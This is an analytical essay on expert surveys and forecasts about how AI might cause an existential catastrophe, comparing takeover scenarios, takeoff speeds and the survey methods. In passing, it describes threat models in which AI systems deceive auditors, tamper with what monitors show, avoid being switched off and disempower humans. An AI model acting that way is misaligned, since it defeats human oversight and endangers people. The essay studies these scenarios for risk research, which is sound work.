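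Hardly any respondents thought all six options equally likely, which would have meant giving each about 17%. Of the respondents, 96% gave 10% or less to at least one scenario, 89% to at least two, and 64% to at least three. For 77%, at least one scenario got 5% or less, and for 51%, at least two did. A person who gives three scenarios no more than 10% each has at least 70% left for the other three options, provided the answers add up to 100%.

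These percentages show that individuals had definite views. Different people must have dismissed different scenarios, because the medians were almost the same. If everyone had dismissed the same three, the percentages could have been just as high, but those three would have had much lower medians than the others.

Rohin Shah drew the same conclusion when he summarised the survey in his *Alignment Newsletter* in June 2021. He wrote that the scenarios came out roughly equal even though individual researchers were opinionated, and he took this as another reason not to rely on the overall probabilities in Bensinger's survey. However, two researchers who disagree about how a catastrophe would happen can still agree on how likely it is, and both may be right about that probability. Their agreement would then support the number less than agreement based on the same argument, since each would think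 the other had the wrong reasons.

The "other" option had the highest median, and some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind. According to the organisers, most of these had no public write-up, and the rest had received less study than the five named scenarios. The organisers saw this as a reason to look for new scenarios as well as analyse the known ones in more depth. They noted that the single-AI scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others, although its median and mean were no higher.

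### Measuring the disagreement

For the single-AI takeover scenario, a quarter of respondents answered 5% or less and a quarter answered 20% or more, an interquartile range of 15 percentage points. The interquartile ranges for the six options ran from 15 to 31 points, so the middle half of respondents were at least as close together on this scenario as on any other. Long discussion of the scenario may have brought people's estimates closer, though this can't be tested with the survey data.

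That range leaves out the people who gave 70% or more, so the organisers also reported the mean absolute deviation. If *n* people give answers *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ with mean *m*, it is

(|*x*₁ − *m*| + |*x*₂ − *m*| + … + |*x*ₙ − *m*|) / *n*.

The spread of answers is zero if everyone agrees. It was 13 points for the single-AI scenario and ranged from 9 to 18 points across the six options.

To put these numbers in proportion, the organisers imagined a group divided evenly into six camps, each certain of a different option. For any one scenario, a sixth of the group would answer 100% and five sixths would answer 0%, so the mean would be about 16.7%. The answers of 100% are 83.3 points from the mean, and the answers of 0% are 16.7 points from it. The mean absolute deviation is

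1/6 × 83.3 + 5/6 × 16.7 ≈ 13.9 + 13.9 ≈ 28 points.

No set of answers with the same mean can have a larger deviation, because everyone in this group is at one end of the scale or the other. The 13 points observed for the single-AI scenario are a little under half of that maximum. A group would have the same deviation if a third of its members answered 35% and the rest answered 6.5%. Those answers differ by a factor of more than five, but nobody in the group would be certain.

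The organisers concluded that there was "considerable disagreement", because the deviations were large compared with the probabilities themselves. Part of the spread may be noise. The median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6 (as certain as one is about a fair die). A respondent who is that unsure might well give a different number a week later. Nobody answered the survey twice, so it is unclear how much of the spread reflects lasting differences of opinion.

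The respondents also did not fall into obvious schools of thought. Clarke reported that answers to the different scenarios were only weakly correlated, though he said the correlations might have been stronger if respondents had not skipped scenarios they had barely considered. Distinct camps, such as one worried about AI with the wrong goals and another worried about human aggression, would probably have produced clearer patterns. Alexander, who discussed the unpublished full paper, reported that respondents in government and policy were slightly more concerned about war and misuse, while technical respondents were slightly more concerned about AI with the wrong goals. He estimated the difference from a graph as roughly 10% versus 15%.

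### Totals that do not quite add up

Misaligned AI still accounted for a large part of what respondents expected. The organisers added up each person's probabilities for the single-AI, influence-seeking and easy-to-measure-goals scenarios, and the median of these totals was 50%. Adding the three scenarios' medians gives only 30% to 37.5%. If three people each gave 50% to a different scenario and nothing to the other two, every scenario would have a median of 0%, even though each person's total would be 50%. The median total is therefore a better guide to how worried respondents were about misaligned AI in general.

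The means are harder to interpret. If every respondent had divided exactly 100% among the six options, the six means would also total 100%. One mean is 25% and the other five are in a published range that starts at 15%, so they total 100% only if all five are exactly 15%.

A comparison of AI takeover scenarios posted on LessWrong in September 2021, which used a draft of the full paper, gives means of 16% for single-AI takeover, 16% for influence-seeking and 18% for easy-to-measure goals. With at least 15% each for war and misuse and 25% for "other", the total is at least 105%. Rounding could account for about three of the five extra points.

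The same comparison gives war and misuse a combined 26%, which conflicts with the organisers' own report. The report gives each a mean of at least 15%, so their total should be at least 30%, or 29% if both means were rounded up. The comparison also gives 49% for the three misaligned-AI scenarios together. Subtracting this and the 25% for "other" from 100% leaves exactly 26%, so the figure was probably calculated this way, which works only if the means add up to 100%.

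The instruction to skip unfamiliar scenarios could explain the excess. If one respondent gives war 20% and everything else 80%, while another skips war and gives everything else 100%, the mean for war is 20%, from a single answer, and the mean for everything else is 90%, for a total of 110%. Overlap between the scenarios could have a similar effect, because a respondent who thinks two of them might happen together could reasonably give numbers that total more than 100%.

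The discrepancy is a few points, and the five scenarios are still roughly equal. But the means cannot be used to rank them, because the difference between 16% and 18% is smaller than the error in the total.

### Why most respondents had lowered their estimate of single-AI takeover

Sixty-nine percent of respondents reported that their probability for the single-AI scenario had fallen since their first year in AI safety or governance. The organisers warned against concluding from this that most of the field had come to doubt a fast takeoff. Respondents might have come to think that some other catastrophe was relatively more likely to happen first, without finding a fast takeoff or the scenario's other premises any less plausible.

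Suppose, for example, that a researcher thinks an AI catastrophe is 20% likely and could happen only through single-AI takeover. Given a catastrophe, the probability of single-AI takeover is then 100%. The researcher reads Christiano and adds another 20 percentage points for the influence-seeking scenario. The overall probability of catastrophe rises to 40% and the conditional probability of single-AI takeover falls to 50%, although the researcher still thinks single-AI takeover is 20% likely overall.

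Timing can also lower the probability of a single-AI takeover. If many influence-seeking AIs take control in the 2030s, there may be no human-run laboratory left in the 2040s to build a system that takes over the world alone. A researcher who accepts this may still believe that such a system would improve very quickly if anyone built it.

Some decline was to be expected anyway, because researchers who had joined earlier had fewer competing explanations to consider. According to the organisers, almost all the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. The figure also relies on respondents' memories of their earlier views, and the organisers did not publish the size of the changes. Anyone who had stopped believing in the scenario and left the field would not have received the survey, so the proportion among everyone who had ever entered the field could be higher.

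### Weaknesses in the questions

The options overlapped, and several respondents complained about this. The descriptions prevented some double counting, such as of misuse in a war, but not all of it. In Christiano's influence-seeking scenario, a war may be the shock that makes AI systems across the economy stop cooperating with people. If AI developments had also made the war worse, a respondent could reasonably have counted the catastrophe under war or influence-seeking, or divided it between the two.

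The organisers had tried to avoid this. Before the launch they held about ten calls in which a tester completed the draft while thinking aloud. Testers sometimes suggested reversing changes that earlier testers had proposed, including on whether to make the scenarios mutually exclusive. Clarke later thought that the survey had asked for exact probabilities of things that nobody had yet clearly defined. Respondents could therefore have interpreted the questions differently without the organisers noticing. Clarke recommended more open-ended questions, or interviews in which the interviewer can check what the person means.

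The label "Superintelligence", which the organisers came to regret, was also ambiguous. A respondent thinking of Bostrom's whole book instead of the survey's description could have included slower takeovers or takeovers by several systems. That would have raised the estimate for the single-AI scenario and lowered the estimates for others.

The meaning of a catastrophe "due to AI" was also unclear. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* defined it as one that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader noticed that this definition covers disasters that AI might have prevented. For example, suppose a nuclear war destroys civilisation in 2050, before anyone has built AGI. The definition would count this catastrophe as due to AI if an aligned AGI would have stopped the war.

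The organisers replied that they had meant to include such cases and should have said so in the instructions. They guessed that most respondents had not thought of these cases. But one respondent recalled being unsure whether to count them, and another reader objected that the definition combined the danger of too much AI with the danger of too little. The organisers answered that humanity could have avoided either kind of disaster by making different decisions about AI.

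The ambiguity affects the "other" option most. A nuclear war that AI might have prevented does not fit the description of war, which covers only wars that developments in AI made worse. A pandemic that a better AI could have stopped does not fit any named scenario. Respondents who counted these disasters would have had to put them under "other", so some of the 20% median may reflect such disasters rather than unfamiliar ways for AI to go wrong.

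The instruction to skip scenarios kept out uninformed guesses, but it probably affected all five named options and may have raised their estimates, especially for the less discussed scenarios. People who have spent many hours on a scenario tend to take it seriously. If people who found a scenario far-fetched never spent an hour thinking about it, their low estimates are missing from its average.

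The organisers also did not preregister their analysis, that is, commit beforehand to how they would interpret the data. They drew conclusions from the answers, received feedback that the conclusions were flawed, and tried again. This matters little for simple results such as the medians, which anyone would have calculated, but more for the figures chosen to illustrate disagreement, because the organisers could pick from many possible thresholds after seeing the answers. They described the survey as one piece of evidence among many and told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

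### Scenarios between the options

The September 2021 comparison shows why respondents might have had trouble fitting their views into the options. It covers seven published stories of AI takeover, which it defines as AI systems with goals that are undesirable by human standards making the most consequential decisions about the future. The stories differ mainly in whether AI abilities jump suddenly, whether one system or many take over, and what is wrong with the systems' goals.

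An AI system's goals can go wrong in two ways. In *outer misalignment*, developers train the system to pursue a poor substitute for what people want, and it does. For example, an AI might maximise reported profit because its developers rewarded reported profit. In *inner misalignment*, the system picks up some other goal during training and performs well because doing so helps it gain influence. Such an AI might care only about not being switched off, and earn profits so that nobody switches it off.

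| Story | AI progress | Who takes over | Goals | Nearest option in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Brain in a box", the classic single-AI story | Sudden | One system | Outer or inner misaligned | Single-AI takeover |
| "Flash economy" (Andrew Critch) | Sudden, over several months | Several systems | Outer misaligned: maximise production | None |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | Gradual | Many systems | Outer misaligned: easily measured targets | Easy-to-measure goals |
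| "Another (outer) alignment failure story" (Christiano) | Gradual | Many systems | Outer misaligned: make the world look good to human judges | Easy-to-measure goals, but with a worse ending |
| "Production web" (Critch) | Gradual | Many systems | Outer misaligned: maximise production | Easy-to-measure goals, but with a worse ending |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Gradual | Many systems | Inner misaligned | Influence-seeking |
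| Gradual takeoff with one winner (Daniel Kokotajlo) | Gradual | One system | Outer or inner misaligned | None |

None of the survey's scenarios exactly matches Kokotajlo's story, in which many AIs work throughout the economy and one of them buys more computing power, improves itself faster than the rest and eventually defeats all opposition. The single-AI scenario comes closest, but in that scenario the system gains its power "quickly". Respondents who thought Kokotajlo's story most likely would have chosen either single-AI takeover or "other", depending on how strictly they read the description.

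In Christiano's later story, one of the two gradual stories with a worse ending, AI systems learn to make the world look good on the sensors and reports their human judges rely on. A factory AI might collude with the auditors to report revenue that does not exist. People discover the fraud and improve the monitoring, which works until the systems are powerful enough to control what the monitors show. At that point, killing or disempowering everyone who might interfere is the surest way to keep the results looking good. The survey's easy-to-measure-goals option does not clearly cover this ending, because that option has humans losing only "some influence".

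According to the comparison, humans keep some control for longer when the measures a system is optimizing better reflect what people care about. In part 1 of *What failure looks like*, these measures may be rich enough that AI systems could not easily kill everyone without the deaths affecting their measured results. The comparison gives perhaps an even chance that the systems would leave some humans alive, though mostly powerless. With cruder measures, such as total output, systems could use up the drinking water or the oxygen and still score well, and the point of no return would come earlier.

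Its authors had also read respondents' descriptions of "other scenarios", and at least a few were variations on the three misaligned-AI options. They therefore thought that the takeover stories in their comparison covered between 50% and 75% of the probability that respondents had assigned, and probably closer to 50%. On this reading, 50% is probably too low a figure for all the misaligned-AI scenarios together.

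### How readers interpreted the results

Alexander expected researchers to rate war and misuse as more likely than the single-AI scenario. He reasoned that even if the speculation about superintelligence were entirely correct, people with less advanced AI could destroy the world before anyone built a superintelligence. He was surprised that the researchers rated all the scenarios about equally likely.

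However early a war or an attack comes, it counts in this survey only if it ends humanity's long-term prospects. Respondents might have expected AI-assisted wars and terrorism to come earlier and more often than AI takeover, but thought that nearly all of them would leave survivors who could rebuild. A hostile AI in control of the world would by definition be hard to recover from. The choice of respondents may also have affected the results, since many people enter AI safety because they are worried about misaligned AI.

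Alexander concluded that people in the field mostly gave a probability of around 10% to unaligned AI causing human extinction, that their concerns had become more varied, and that they had no unified picture of what would go wrong. The survey supports the second and third conclusions, but the 10% was the median probability of any existential catastrophe due to AI, including those caused by war or misuse and those that humanity survives. The median respondent gave a 50% probability that misaligned AI would be the cause if such a catastrophe occurred, which would suggest a figure of about 5% for that cause, and less for extinction alone. This is only a rough guide, because multiplying two medians does not generally give the median of the products. Individual answers to the overall question ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

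In 2023 another reader, Maxime Riche, tried to use the survey to set research priorities. He matched each scenario to a field that might prevent it and concluded that, based only on the size of the problem, improving cooperation would be about half as valuable as working on the hard parts of AI alignment. Clarke replied that respondents had been very uncertain, that the scenarios overlapped, and that fields and scenarios did not match one to one, since better cooperation, for instance, could make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely.

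Riche answered, reasonably, that uncertainty was a reason to spread effort across several fields. He also said that the misaligned-AI scenarios did not overlap much with war and misuse. As he acknowledged, his calculation depended on treating the size of a problem separately from how much anyone can do about it. Working on a scenario with a probability of 10% might do more good than working on one with 16% if a modest treaty would help with the first and nobody knows how to prevent the second.

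### The unpublished paper and later studies

The organisers never seem to have published their full paper. In June 2021 they wrote that they might publish it later and offered to share it on request. In August Alexander described it as not public, and the September comparison cited it as a preprint titled "Existential Risks from AI: A Survey of Expert Opinion". In May 2023, AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* still quoted only the abbreviated report. The organisers had promised participants that only the three of them would see the raw answers, so other researchers could not check the figures or explain the discrepancy in the means.

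Little evidence of this kind existed. AI Impacts lists six surveys of AI experts in general but only two of AI safety and governance experts, this one and Bensinger's. A later survey of AI experts' familiarity with ideas from AI safety still reported a lack of data on which scenarios experts found most plausible. Later studies have approached the question differently, and none allows a direct comparison with 2020.

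For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts, a method Clarke had recommended, and asked them, among other things, how AI was most likely to cause an existential catastrophe. Many gave what McLean called the traditional answer, takeover by misaligned AI. But McLean met more opposition to standard views than expected and thought the field was more divided on many important questions than an outsider might suppose. Many of the experts expected the first human-level AI to be a larger version of current language models, the systems behind chatbots, with some additions. The interviews are consistent with the 2020 survey, in which misaligned AI was the largest concern but far from the only one. Seventeen interviews are too few to show whether its share had changed.

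*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 AI Impacts survey of researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey asked how much concern each of eleven possible developments deserved, and more than half of the developments received "substantial" or "extreme" concern from more than half of respondents. Respondents could rate every development as extremely concerning, whereas the people who answered in 2020 had to weigh explanations of one catastrophe against each other. The 2023 ratings therefore indicate which developments AI researchers take seriously, but not which they would consider the likely cause if a catastrophe occurred.

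*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a larger study, probably the source of the MIT AI Risk Initiative figures that NDTV cited. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's earlier answers. It ran in late 2025 with 272 experts, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial research contributions. Each rated only the areas they knew about, so the number of answers per area ranged from 34 to 163.

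They expected the five most severe harms over the next five years to come from dangerous AI capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. The weapons and power categories resemble the war and misuse options offered in 2020. But the results are hard to compare with the earlier ones, because the forecast ends around 2030 and covers harms far smaller than existential ones. A researcher who expects misaligned AI to take over in 2040 would have no reason to rate it highly in this forecast.

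Attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, surveyed in February 2026, had views closer to those of the 2020 group. They rated whether the community working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into each category of risk, from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). "AI-enabled human takeover", such as a permanent authoritarian state, had a mean of +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. Takeover by misaligned AI had a mean of −0.14. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less.

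These answers do not show that respondents thought a human takeover was more likely than an AI takeover. A respondent could think misaligned AI is the greater danger and still want the next grant to go elsewhere, because so many people already work on that problem. A critic also pointed out that the question was unclear about whether the total budget was fixed.

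## Takeoff speed and a single winner

Neither Bensinger's survey nor the scenario survey included a question about how fast AI would advance. The scenario survey's single-AI option described a hostile system that "quickly" becomes able to dominate the world, so a respondent who gave it a low probability may have doubted the speed, the lone winner or the hostile goals. Of the four exercises, only the LessWrong poll, *AGI Predictions*, separated these things. Amanda Ngo of Ought and Ben Pace posted it on 20 November 2020.

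### The questions

Ngo and Pace asked about many aspects of AGI. These questions concern takeoff and its outcome:

- *Overall risk*: will AGI cause an existential catastrophe, assuming that everyone then working on AI alignment carries on?
- *Risk without the community*: will AGI cause one if everyone in the alignment research community stops all work directly intended to improve AI safety that same day? The community meant people at organisations such as MIRI and FHI, company safety teams and independent researchers.
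- *Slow takeoff*: will world output double over four years before it first doubles within one year, as in Christiano's test?
- *Risk given a slow takeoff*, and *risk given a fast takeoff*: will AGI cause an existential catastrophe if the four-year doubling comes first, and will it do so if a one-year doubling comes without one?
- *Single winner*: will a single AGI or AGI project achieve a decisive strategic advantage?
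- *Arms race*: two years before anyone builds superintelligent AGI, will at least two companies, projects or countries at the cutting edge be competing, with each less than two years behind the other?

The organisers chose Christiano's test because people used "slow" and "continuous" in different senses, but they mistakenly asked when the growth of world output would double, rather than output itself. A reader pointed out that growth doubles when it goes from 0.5% to 1% a year, which can happen in an ordinary recovery. People had already answered, so the organisers added corrected versions of the three takeoff questions and left the old ones in place. Some of the answers on takeoff speed therefore concern a much less dramatic event than the organisers intended.

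### The averages on record

An unsigned spreadsheet of forecasts from several websites, and a similar list, record some of the poll's averages. The spreadsheet is undated, but it includes a forecasting question written after 12 December 2020, so its figures come from at least three weeks after the poll opened. The averages are probably means, since the median of people's clicks would rarely be a number like 61.63%.

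| Question | Average | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Will a single AGI or AGI project achieve a decisive strategic advantage? | 61.6% | 115 |
| Will AGI come from deep learning with small variations? | 33.5% | 110 |
| Will more than half of AGI researchers agree with safety concerns by 2030? | 42.7% | 107 |
| Will an existential catastrophe happen before AGI? | 11.8% | 100 |
| Will there be another "AI winter", a period of reduced funding and interest, before AGI? | 28.6% | 95 |
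| Will AGI need more than three breakthroughs on the level of deep learning? | 25.4% | 84 |
| Before AGI, will people learn of an example of catastrophic deceptive misalignment? | 56.9% | 35 |

Averages are missing for the overall risk, the risk without the community, the slow-takeoff question, both conditional risks and the arms race. The available figures directly show what LessWrong users thought about a single winner, but not how many expected a fast takeoff.

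The average of 62% for a decisive strategic advantage suggests that the typical participant thought one project would probably pull far ahead. This is closer to Bostrom's picture than to Christiano's, in which many AI systems spread through the economy. It is much weaker evidence that participants expected a single-AI takeover, because the winner could be a company or government whose AI does as it is told, or might never use its lead to dominate the world. For example, a participant who gave 62% to a single winner, and a one in five chance that this winner would be a hostile AI, would put a single-AI takeover at about 12%.

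A single winner also doesn't imply a fast takeoff. In Kokotajlo's story from the previous section, AI progresses gradually and one system still defeats all the others. A fast takeoff makes a decisive lead easier to gain, but a reader could arrive at 62% whether they expect a fast or a gradual takeoff.

The question about deceptive misalignment provides some indirect evidence on speed. A reader added it in the comments to ask whether people expected to catch an AI that pretended to have the right goals and killed, or nearly killed, at least a few people. The reader suggested several reasons this might not happen, including a fast takeoff, in which no AI is ever clever enough to deceive people but clumsy enough to get caught. Someone sure of a fast takeoff should therefore have given a low answer. The average of 57% suggests that many of the 35 participants expected a period with AIs of middling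 ability, though such a small group may not resemble the 115 who answered the question about a single winner.

### Individual answers

Some of the answers to the overall-risk question appear in the comments under the poll. At one point the three highest were 85%, 80% and 76%. The participant who answered 85% asked why everyone else was so optimistic, and whether they had learned that the problem was easier, or civilisation more competent, than people had believed.

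A participant who had answered 40% replied that there were many ways to avoid the catastrophe. Researchers might solve alignment, the worry about AGI might be mistaken, or AGI might never arrive because of a global totalitarian regime, an AI winter or a pandemic. His 40% therefore accounted for the chance that AGI never arrives. If he thought AGI was 80% likely to arrive, his answer would imply a 50% risk if it did. The organisers did not ask anyone to assume that AGI would arrive, so two people who agreed about its dangers could give different answers because they disagreed about whether anyone would build it.

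Another participant had lowered his estimate from about two thirds to one half because he thought the safety teams at the big AI projects were doing very good work. But he selected 58% because he was feeling pessimistic.

The answers on the alignment community's influence caused more argument. Kokotajlo put the risk at 53% with the community's work and 93% without it. A commenter calculated that these figures imply the work has about a 43% chance (40 of the 93 points) of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. Everything else that might prevent one has a combined chance of only 7%, including the possibilities that the companies solve the problem themselves or that there was never much of a problem. The commenter found this hard to justify, because developers have to make an AI system do roughly what they want for it to be useful.

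Kokotajlo answered that he had made both judgments quickly and might have made a mistake. He stood by the 7% because he thought that without the community, fewer, less capable and less determined people would work on the problem. He was less sure of the 53%. A second participant had taken the question to mean a world in which nobody cared about safety, and lowered their answer after seeing that the question concerned only one community. The participant who gave 40% had also cut his estimate for the case without the community from 70% to 60% after rereading the question.

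### Checking the answers against each other

One commenter noticed that four of the questions were linked. If every takeoff is either slow or fast, the overall risk is the average of the two conditional risks, weighted by the chance of each kind of takeoff:

overall risk = (chance of slow takeoff × risk given slow) + (chance of fast takeoff × risk given fast).

Suppose a participant thinks a slow takeoff is 70% likely, and puts the risk at 30% if takeoff is slow and 60% if it is fast. The overall risk should then be 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 60% = 39%. If the participant had put the overall risk at 65%, at least one of the four answers would have to be wrong, because a weighted average can't exceed the larger of the two numbers being averaged.

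The commenter who raised this had an intuitive figure of 41% for the risk given a fast takeoff, but his other three answers implied 47.6%, and he decided to enter the calculated number. Another reader objected that this favored the first three answers only because he gave them first. This reader thought he should instead adjust all four until they agreed with each other and still seemed right.

The objection matters most for people who think one kind of takeoff is unlikely. For example, a participant might put the overall risk at 40%, the chance of a slow takeoff at 90%, and the risk given a slow takeoff at 35%. The risk given a fast takeoff must then be (40% − 0.9 × 35%) / 0.1 = 85%. Raising the estimate for a slow takeoff from 35% to 38% would lower that result to 58%. Because a three-point change in one rough guess moves the result by 27 points, an intuitive estimate may well be more reliable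 than the calculation.

The formula also cannot test the poll's averages, even if all of them were available. Imagine two participants whose answers are each perfectly consistent:

| | Chance of slow takeoff | Risk given slow | Risk given fast | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant A | 90% | 10% | 20% | 11% |
| Participant B | 10% | 60% | 90% | 87% |
| Average | 50% | 35% | 55% | 49% |

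Applying the formula to the three averages gives 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 55% = 45%, not 49%. The results differ because the person who expects a fast takeoff also thinks AI is more dangerous in general, and averaging each column separately loses that connection. In the poll, the number of people who answered also varied by question, which would add to the mismatch.

### Where the doubling test fails

The formula assumes that one of the two doublings happens, which another commenter did not accept. He put a lot of probability on AI killing everyone before world output had grown that fast, so both conditional questions applied only if he was wrong. He wrote that if humanity survived for even a few years alongside AI that could double output in that time, things were probably not as bad as he had thought.

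His objection shows that someone can answer all four questions consistently and still break the formula. The following numbers illustrate a view of this kind:

| What happens | Probability | Risk in that case | Share of overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four-year doubling comes first | 30% | 20% | 6 points |
| A one-year doubling comes without a four-year doubling before it | 10% | 50% | 5 points |
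| AI kills everyone before output doubles at either speed | 50% | 100% | 50 points |
| Output never doubles at either speed, and AI causes no catastrophe | 10% | 0% | 0 points |

This person would answer 61% to the poll's overall risk question, 30% to the slow-takeoff question, and 20% and 50% to the two conditional questions. The formula would treat the remaining 70% as fast takeoffs with a 50% risk, for a total of 6% + 35% = 41%. The person would seem to contradict themselves, because their overall answer would be 20 points above that total and higher than both conditional risks, which should be impossible. The 20-point gap comes entirely from cases that neither conditional question covers.

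This is a serious defect, because those cases include the takeoff that MIRI had in mind. A system that takes control within days leaves no time for economic output to double. Christiano's test works well for his own question, whether the world will get several years of notice, but a world that fails it may have had a sudden takeoff or no takeoff at all. Someone who held MIRI's view could answer "no" to the slow-takeoff question, but then had nowhere to report the risk that worried them most. Their answer to the fast-takeoff risk question would apply only to a world they considered unlikely, in which humans survive long enough to measure a year of 100% growth.

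The test can also classify very similar histories differently. If world output grows by 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% in four successive years, it grows 1.94-fold in total, just short of doubling. If it then doubles in the fifth year, the takeoff counts as fast, despite four years of accelerating growth. If growth in the fourth year were 45% instead of 40%, output would grow 2.01-fold over the four years and the takeoff would count as slow.

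Under this test, recovery from a war or depression could also count as a fast takeoff. One commenter thought the next doubling of world output would most likely come during recovery from a severe slump. If a war cut output from 100 to 45 and it returned to 90 the following year, output would have doubled in one year, even though the economy would still be smaller than before the war and AI might have had nothing to do with it. Some later forecasting questions avoid this by requiring output to exceed its level in every previous year by a set percentage.

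### Who answered, and what they could see

The poll was open to any LessWrong user, regardless of background in AI alignment. Some participants, including Kokotajlo, worked in the field, but the averages combine their answers with those of people who had only read about AI risk on the site. The 62% for a single winner is therefore an average for interested readers who chose to respond, and the average among researchers may have been higher or lower.

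Participants could also see who had voted for what. One reader suggested hiding the answers until people had voted, since seeing them could be a strong influence. Another wrote that this time they had tried not to update too much on other people's predictions. This participant put the chance of another AI winter at 70%, against an average of 29%, but said they would probably defer to a better aggregate.

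There is some evidence that people change their forecasts after seeing other people's. Earlier in 2020, fourteen users had posted forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive, and Ngo discussed the results in *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*. Two participants revised their forecasts in the thread, and several others did so elsewhere. One of the two, Ethan Perez, later wrote that he would have revised his more aggressively if the tool had made it easy to average it with other people's. Ngo's team calculated a mixture of his forecast and another participant's, which had a median of 2040, compared with 2046 for his own. Perez wanted to see each person's independent forecast beside the one they gave after seeing everyone else's. The AGI poll did not collect these separately, so its answers probably agree more than independent ones would have.

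Showing names could also have lowered the estimates. One participant admitted they were often tempted to play down how likely they thought a catastrophe was, for fear that people would drive themselves mad with worry. It is unclear from the comment whether they gave a lower number in the poll.

Readers also interpreted "AGI" differently. The organisers defined it as one unified system, and a reader asked whether this excluded catastrophes caused by many AIs, such as an economy of advanced AIs that pollutes the world until humans die out. A strict reading might exclude the influence-seeking and easy-to-measure-goals scenarios, and the overall-risk question would then cover little more than catastrophes caused by a single AI. Participants who read it this way would have given lower answers than those who included everything AI systems might do together.

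### Later forecasts

Expert opinion on takeoff speed is easy to summarise too loosely. Mandel (2023), a psychologist at York University who studied public forecasts and opinion data on AGI, wrote that AI was projected to reach human level within roughly two decades and that many experts expected it to far surpass human intelligence rapidly afterwards. But one expert could use "rapidly" to mean days, which would agree with MIRI's view, while another could use it to mean ten years, which would not.

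In AI Impacts' 2016 survey of AI researchers at large, respondents gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive within two years of human-level AI, so most evidently did not expect a jump within days. But the survey took place four years before the LessWrong poll.

More recent figures come from Metaculus, where many users have no background in AI research. Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) has collected forecasts on Christiano's test since March 2018. In April 2025 its 221 forecasters put the chance that the four-year doubling would come first at 57%, with a range of 40% to 65%, so they leaned slightly towards a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition.

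The remaining 43% does not all represent fast takeoffs. On a related question, forecasters in October 2025 gave a 43% chance that world output would double within a four-year period before 2050. If the two groups held similar views, much of the 57% must refer to doublings after 2050, or some forecasters must have assumed that one of the doublings would eventually happen. It is therefore hard to say how much of the remaining 43% represents an abrupt takeoff and how much represents a world in which growth never speeds up.

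In 2026, Metaculus users also estimated that about 28 months would pass between the first "weak" AGI, which meets a less demanding definition, and the first superintelligence, with a range of 8 months to nearly 10 years. The whole range counts as a moderate takeoff under Bostrom's categories, as AI Impacts gives them, and is far slower than a fast takeoff.

However, 28 months is also shorter than four years. If superintelligence arrives that soon after weak AGI and output then doubles within a year, a complete four-year doubling could come first only if it began well before weak AGI. Forecasters who expect a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's sense can therefore expect a fast one in Christiano's, depending on how much the AI systems before AGI speed up the economy and how long growth takes to respond to superintelligence.

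Forecasts of that growth have become more modest. Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) is about whether world output will grow by at least 30% in some year within 15 years of human-level AI. The spreadsheet that preserves the LessWrong averages lists 77%, from 106 forecasts. By October 2025 the figure was 58%, from 174 forecasters. Output would double in a little over two and a half years at a sustained 30%, but a single such year is enough for a "yes", so some of the 58% may be for growth that falls short of Christiano's test. The fall may also be due to new forecasters with different views, so it does not show that the original ones changed their minds.

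Forecasters also disagreed about whether rapid growth or AGI would come first, the main dispute between Christiano and fast-takeoff proponents. For Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed*, 63 people estimated the gap between AGI and the first year in which world output is 25% higher than in every previous year. Their central estimate was about four years, but the range ran from about −2 to 15 years, with a substantial share of the probability on each side of zero.

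## How far the answers lay from MIRI's view

In 2020 and 2021, MIRI believed that AI would probably cause an existential catastrophe, that a single system would take over, and that it would do so soon after reaching roughly human ability. A researcher could share any one of these beliefs and reject the other two. The surveys contain evidence on the first two but almost none on takeoff speed, apart from the LessWrong poll with its flawed doubling test. The best evidence on takeoff speed is therefore what individual researchers wrote at the time.

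### Combining risk and route

Suppose respondent A thinks an AI catastrophe is 90% likely and that, if one happens, there is a 70% chance that MIRI's classic scenario, a takeover by a single AI, is the cause. Respondent B puts these probabilities at 20% and 10%. A's overall probability of a single-AI takeover is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and B's is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. A's figure is about thirty times B's, although their estimates differ only 4.5-fold on the chance of a catastrophe and sevenfold on the chance that a single-AI takeover would be the cause.

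Either number can also mislead on its own. Someone who shares A's 90% estimate but assigns only 10% of it to single-AI takeover gives that scenario a 9% probability. That person is as worried as A overall, but mostly about other scenarios.

Multiplying the surveys' averages in the same way would not give a reliable estimate. Bensinger's mean on the intent question was 40% and the scenario survey's mean for single-AI takeover was 16%, so their product is about 6%. The 16% is a share of all AI catastrophes, including the wars and misuse that Bensinger's 40% leaves out, and the two surveys reached different people.

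Even within a single group, averages don't show how each person's answers were related, as in the LessWrong poll. In both groups below, the average overall risk is 55% and the average probability of single-AI takeover, given a catastrophe, is 40%.

| Group | Respondent | Overall risk | Single-AI takeover, given a catastrophe | Single-AI takeover, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 90% | 70% | 63% |
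| 1 | B | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 2 | C | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 2 | D | 20% | 70% | 14% |

The average in the last column is 32.5% for the first group and 11.5% for the second. Multiplying the averages gives 22% for both groups, which is wrong for each. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked the same people for both numbers, so they could have multiplied each person's two numbers, but their abbreviated report does not include the results.

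### MIRI staff and other researchers on overall risk

On the intent question in Bensinger's survey, the five MIRI respondents had a median of 70% and a mean of 80%, while the 22 who named another employer had a mean of 28%. The MIRI mean is equivalent to odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a drastic loss of value, and the other mean to odds of about 5 to 2 against, a tenfold difference in odds.

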